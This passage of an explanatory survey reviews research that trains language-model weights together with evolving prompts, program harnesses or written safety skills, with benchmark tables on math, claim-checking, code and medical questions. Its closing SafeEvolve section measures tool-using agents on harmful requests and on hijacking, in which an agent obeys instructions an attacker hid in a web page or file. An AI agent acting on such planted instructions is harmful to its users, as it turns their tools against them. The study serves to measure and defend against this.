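The left-hand inequality holds for any weights, because a search that measures scores accurately can always keep the old prompt. An improvement therefore shows that prompting and training are compatible, but not that the developer has found the best pair of weights and prompt (the joint optimum on the right). That pair may require weights that score poorly with the old prompt.

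Tiwari and colleagues found such a case on HoVer-hard, a test of checking claims against several Wikipedia articles. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 16.4%, and optimizing a prompt for it afterward raised that to 19.3%. A model trained while its prompts were also evolving scored 21.2%. Without its evolved prompt, that model scored only 11.6%, so a developer who judged the weights by themselves would have rejected the better pair of weights and prompt. With a prompt optimized for the original model, it scored 17.9%. Nobody knows how close 21.2% is to the score of the best possible pair.

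### Generating prompts and adapters from one network

*Prompt and Parameter Co-Optimization for Large Language Models* (Bo, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MetaTuner, which generates a new prompt and a new LoRA adapter for every request. One network takes the request as input, and its shared lower layers feed two branches. One branch writes the prompt in plain language, and the other produces the adapter. A second model then answers the request using both. Because words are discrete, training can't adjust the prompt in tiny steps as it adjusts weights. Bo and colleagues therefore sample prompts, keep those that led to correct answers, and train the prompt branch to write similar ones.

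These are the results with Qwen2.5 7B, in per cent. The single-method columns show the best of four methods each.

| Task | Prompt only | Fine-tuning only | Alternation, as in Soylu and colleagues | MetaTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 32.67 | 43.78 | 41.56 | 48.67 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.06 | 63.68 | 67.93 | 78.92 |
| Multi-step questions (HotpotQA) | 43.90 | 45.85 | 52.30 | 54.56 |
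| Common sense (CosmosQA) | 84.80 | 87.90 | 89.80 | 92.25 |

MetaTuner, which optimizes prompts and weights together, beat the better of the two single methods on every task, by about four to nine points. Simply alternating between prompt and weight optimization did worse than the better single method on both kinds of mathematics, although Bo and colleagues write that hybrid methods consistently win.

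Joint training may explain little of MetaTuner's lead. Bo and colleagues fine-tuned both models separately before joint training began, and removing either branch's part of that stage lowered accuracy by only about one point. MetaTuner also has to run a second language model before each answer. Because MetaTuner writes a new prompt for every request, a studio could read any of the prompts but couldn't approve a page of rules in advance.

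### Changing the program around the model

In an agent, the prompt is only part of the text and code around the model. *WHALE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) optimizes the whole surrounding program, or harness, which also controls how tools work, what the model sees of their results, and when it has to stop. The method alternates between two phases. In one, the model attempts each problem eight times and trains on its correct attempts. In the other, Claude Opus 4.7 reads the logs, writes new versions of the program, and keeps the one that scores best on 256 problems.

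For comparison, Kim and colleagues ran a version that could change only the prompts and weights. The scores are the percentage correct for small Qwen3.5 models.

| Method | Search questions | Mathematics | Chess puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 38.29 | 0.42 | 19.82 |
| Weights only | 38.27 | 15.42 | 22.17 |
| Prompts and weights | 35.34 | 17.92 | 25.68 |
| Program and weights (WHALE) | 48.34 | 24.79 | 29.83 |

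Combining prompts and weights beat either alone on mathematics and chess, but training alone did better on search questions. WHALE scored highest on all three. It received the full training budget of one baseline plus the full search budget of the other, but the totals were similar. WHALE took about 382,000 scored attempts to reach its best result on search questions, compared with 530,000 for training alone, and 720,000 on mathematics, compared with 645,000. Kim and colleagues report each method's best score on the test itself, which inflates all the scores, especially on the 60 mathematics problems.

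The starting program for search questions was also easy to improve, since it gave the model only one short passage per search and two turns. A studio that already has a decent program should expect a smaller improvement.

Short phases worked much better than long ones. When Kim and colleagues finished all the training before starting the program search, the scores were 43.02% on search questions and 15.63% on mathematics. They think long training adapts a model too closely to a program that the search is about to replace. The mathematics results also show why the search shouldn't come first. The untrained model reached its length limit before finishing 96% of its answers, and 60 rounds of program search raised the share with a readable final answer by only 0.6 points, compared with 3.5 points from six rounds after a little training.

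### How Fast-Slow Training works

Tiwari and colleagues call their method Fast-Slow Training, with the prompts as the fast part and the weights as the slow part. GEPA evolves prompts for the current model and returns four or eight that do well on different problems. The model then trains for six steps with reinforcement learning. It answers each problem eight times, with the answers divided evenly among the prompts. GEPA then starts again with the updated model.

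Training compares the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the average for that problem, in units of the standard deviation σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

A positive *A* makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the assistant writes eight troll fights under four prompts, two per prompt, and only the two scenes from one prompt obey the rule. With rewards of 1 for obeying and 0 for breaking it, the average is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so the two good scenes get about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all eight scenes broke the rule, their rewards would be identical and training would have nothing to reinforce, so a single prompt that works is enough to make learning possible.

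On an artificial path-finding task that the model almost never solved at first, the combined method began to succeed around step 50, while reinforcement learning alone stayed near zero for about 250 steps. *P^2O* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses evolved prompts only for such hard problems, then trains the model on the resulting answers with the prompt removed, a form of context distillation guided by rewards. A small Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 63.0% on six mathematics tests, compared with 54.9% for reinforcement learning alone with the same number of scored answers, and it needed no special prompt afterwards.

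### What the combination gained and cost

Tiwari and colleagues compared Fast-Slow Training with reinforcement learning on mathematics, HoVer-hard and CodeIO, which involves predicting the output of code. They estimated each method's ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve to its scores.

| Task | Steps to match reinforcement learning's best | Ceiling, reinforcement learning | Ceiling, combined | Scored answers to match |
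|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 3.0 times fewer | 43.0% | 47.4% | 51% fewer |
| Mathematics | 1.4 times fewer | 46.4% | 49.2% | 16% fewer |
| HoVer-hard | 3.0 times fewer | 17.3% | 25.0% | 51% fewer |

The real gap on HoVer-hard is probably smaller than the gap between the fitted ceilings. In another comparison, reinforcement learning reached 19.7% at its best and the combined method 22.9%, a lead of about three points.

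The answer counts include the answers GEPA used to score prompts, which added 18% to 48% to each step. The combined method does less well on elapsed time. On CodeIO, it needed a third as many steps, but each took 329 seconds instead of 163, so the total time fell by only about a third. If steps also took twice as long in mathematics, the combined method would be slower there. Searching for prompts half as often cut the CodeIO step to 249 seconds, and reusing GEPA's answers for training can save more.

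Re-optimizing the prompts during training mattered. When Tiwari and colleagues optimized a prompt once, froze it and then trained the model, it scored about the same as with reinforcement learning alone (41.5% against 41.4% on CodeIO, and 19.3% against 19.7% on HoVer-hard). Giving that single prompt search a larger budget didn't help. Replacing reinforcement learning with context distillation beat the prompt alone but levelled off below the full method.

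At equal accuracy, the combined method's KL divergence from the starting model was up to 70% lower than reinforcement learning's. In mathematics there was no difference, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to a starting model that followed instructions poorly. The drawback of the low divergence is that some of what the system learned is only in the prompt. Without its prompt, the jointly trained model scored 25.1% on CodeIO, while the model trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 38.1%. A studio that used this method would have to treat the prompt and the weights as a pair, and editing the prompt might hurt performance more than it would with an ordinary model.

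### When the task changes during training

To test training under changing goals, Tiwari and colleagues trained one model continuously for 600 steps and switched the task every 200 steps, from HoVer to CodeIO to physics questions. On CodeIO, the second task, reinforcement learning gained at most 2.6 points (18.5% to 21.1%), while the combined method gained 21.3 points and finished the stage at 39.8%.

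The model might have been forgetting its earlier task or drifting too far from its starting point. The appendix tests replay, which mixes in old problems as a fifth of each batch, to reduce forgetting, and a KL penalty to limit drift. The accuracies on CodeIO at the end of the whole run were as follows.

| Method | CodeIO |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| With replay | 19.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 20.2% |
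| With a prompt optimized once at each switch | 34.2% |
| Fast-Slow Training | 40.6% |

Neither remedy helped, and HoVer scores stayed at 44% to 46% with every method, so forgetting wasn't the problem. About two thirds of the combined method's lead came from a prompt written for the new task, which a developer can also get without training. In a separate experiment, an optimized prompt raised the original model's CodeIO score from 22.8% to 30.2%, well above what reinforcement learning reached after the switch. Continuing to train a model that has specialized in another task can evidently be worse than writing a new prompt for the original model.

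Over all three tasks, the combined method averaged 7.4 points more than reinforcement learning and 2.6 more than the version with one prompt per task, which also had to be told when the task changed. With the tasks in reverse order, the combined method averaged 53.1% against 48.8% for reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning did better on HoVer, now the last task (49.0% against 45.6%). In a run of six easier tasks, both methods learned them all, and most of the combined method's average lead of 4.5 points came from one task, counting animals' legs.

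Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether a model can still learn something new after earlier training. They trained models on mathematics or physics with either reinforcement learning or the combined method, then trained all of them on HoVer-hard with ordinary reinforcement learning. Of the models first trained on physics, the one from the combined method reached 24.2% and the one from reinforcement learning reached 19.9%. Of those first trained on mathematics, the one from reinforcement learning fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there, while the one from the combined method learned nearly as well as a fresh model.

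The smaller drift in the weights, which Tiwari and colleagues credit, can't be the whole explanation. The KL penalty didn't help with changing tasks, and the biggest difference in ability to learn appeared after training on mathematics, where the two methods had produced about the same drift for the same accuracy.

These switches are also less disruptive than a change of rule. Predicting what a program will print doesn't contradict what a model learned from checking claims, whereas changing the rule on scraped knees reverses which scene is better for the same request. The weights also kept training after every switch. To learn whether the combination is as easy to adapt as a prompt, researchers would have to freeze the trained weights, reverse a rule, and change only the prompt.

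### From checkable answers to values and safety rules

Most of these tasks have answers that a program can check, but Tiwari and colleagues also ran one experiment on open-ended medical questions, which do not. Each question has its own list of criteria, and a language model decides which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a listed mistake. As with DRPO's average, a scene graded this way could break an essential rule and still score fairly well.

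The combined method still did better than reinforcement learning alone, but by a smaller margin. With it, OLMo 3 7B reached 77.9% after 500 steps, compared with 74.6% for reinforcement learning, and had a KL divergence of 0.059 instead of 0.071. The combined method matched reinforcement learning's best score in 1.2 times fewer steps on OLMo and 1.7 times fewer on a small Qwen3 model. If GEPA added as many answers per step as on the other tasks, they would offset most or all of the reduction in steps for OLMo. Tiwari and colleagues suspect that a judge's scores are too noisy to guide either prompt or weight optimization as well as checkable answers do.

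Optimizing prompts may not work for aligning a model's behavior with values. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic search for prompts that would make GPT-4o mini's responses match its stated values. The search didn't reliably improve the match, and it made quick responses worse, so the researchers kept their original prompts.

The closest test on safety rules is *SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which used small agents that use tools. A stronger model studies the agent's failures and edits a set of written safety procedures, called skills, keeping an edit only if it improves results on the same tasks. Software adds the relevant skills to the prompt. Mao and colleagues then fine-tune the agent on its successful runs, with the skills in the prompt, and continue with reinforcement learning. In the table, lower numbers are better for harmful requests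 and for hijacking, where the agent obeys an instruction an attacker hid in a web page or file.

| Model and method | Harmful requests (score) | Harmless requests (score) | Hijacked | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, unchanged | 56.45 | 83.09 | 2.37% | 59.79% |
| Skills only | 16.80 | 77.46 | 0.92% | 64.95% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 63.82 | 85.30 | 1.77% | 30.93% |
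| Both | 12.27 | 71.31 | 0.79% | 61.86% |
| Qwen3 4B, unchanged | 34.96 | 43.57 | 13.38% | 44.33% |
| Skills only | 15.17 | 50.54 | 2.03% | 49.48% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 57.11 | 63.16 | 9.77% | 41.24% |
| Both | 15.47 | 63.43 | 2.42% | 60.82% |

Most of the safety gain came from the written skills. With Qwen3.5, adding training made the agent somewhat safer but less useful than skills alone, so the paper's claim that safety improved without a loss of capability holds only for some measures. With Qwen3, adding training made the agent much more useful and left it about as safe, while the share of harmful requests it refused outright rose from 23% to 72%. Which result a developer would prefer depends on how serious a harmful action would be. The studio's written rules would probably also produce most of the gain, so it makes sense to measure how well they work alone before paying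 for training.

Mao and colleagues kept the same safety goals throughout, so their results don't show whether an agent trained with one set of skills would follow a revised set. The skills are easy to revise, and some also helped other models without any training. But a rule change might leave the weights trained alongside them out of date.
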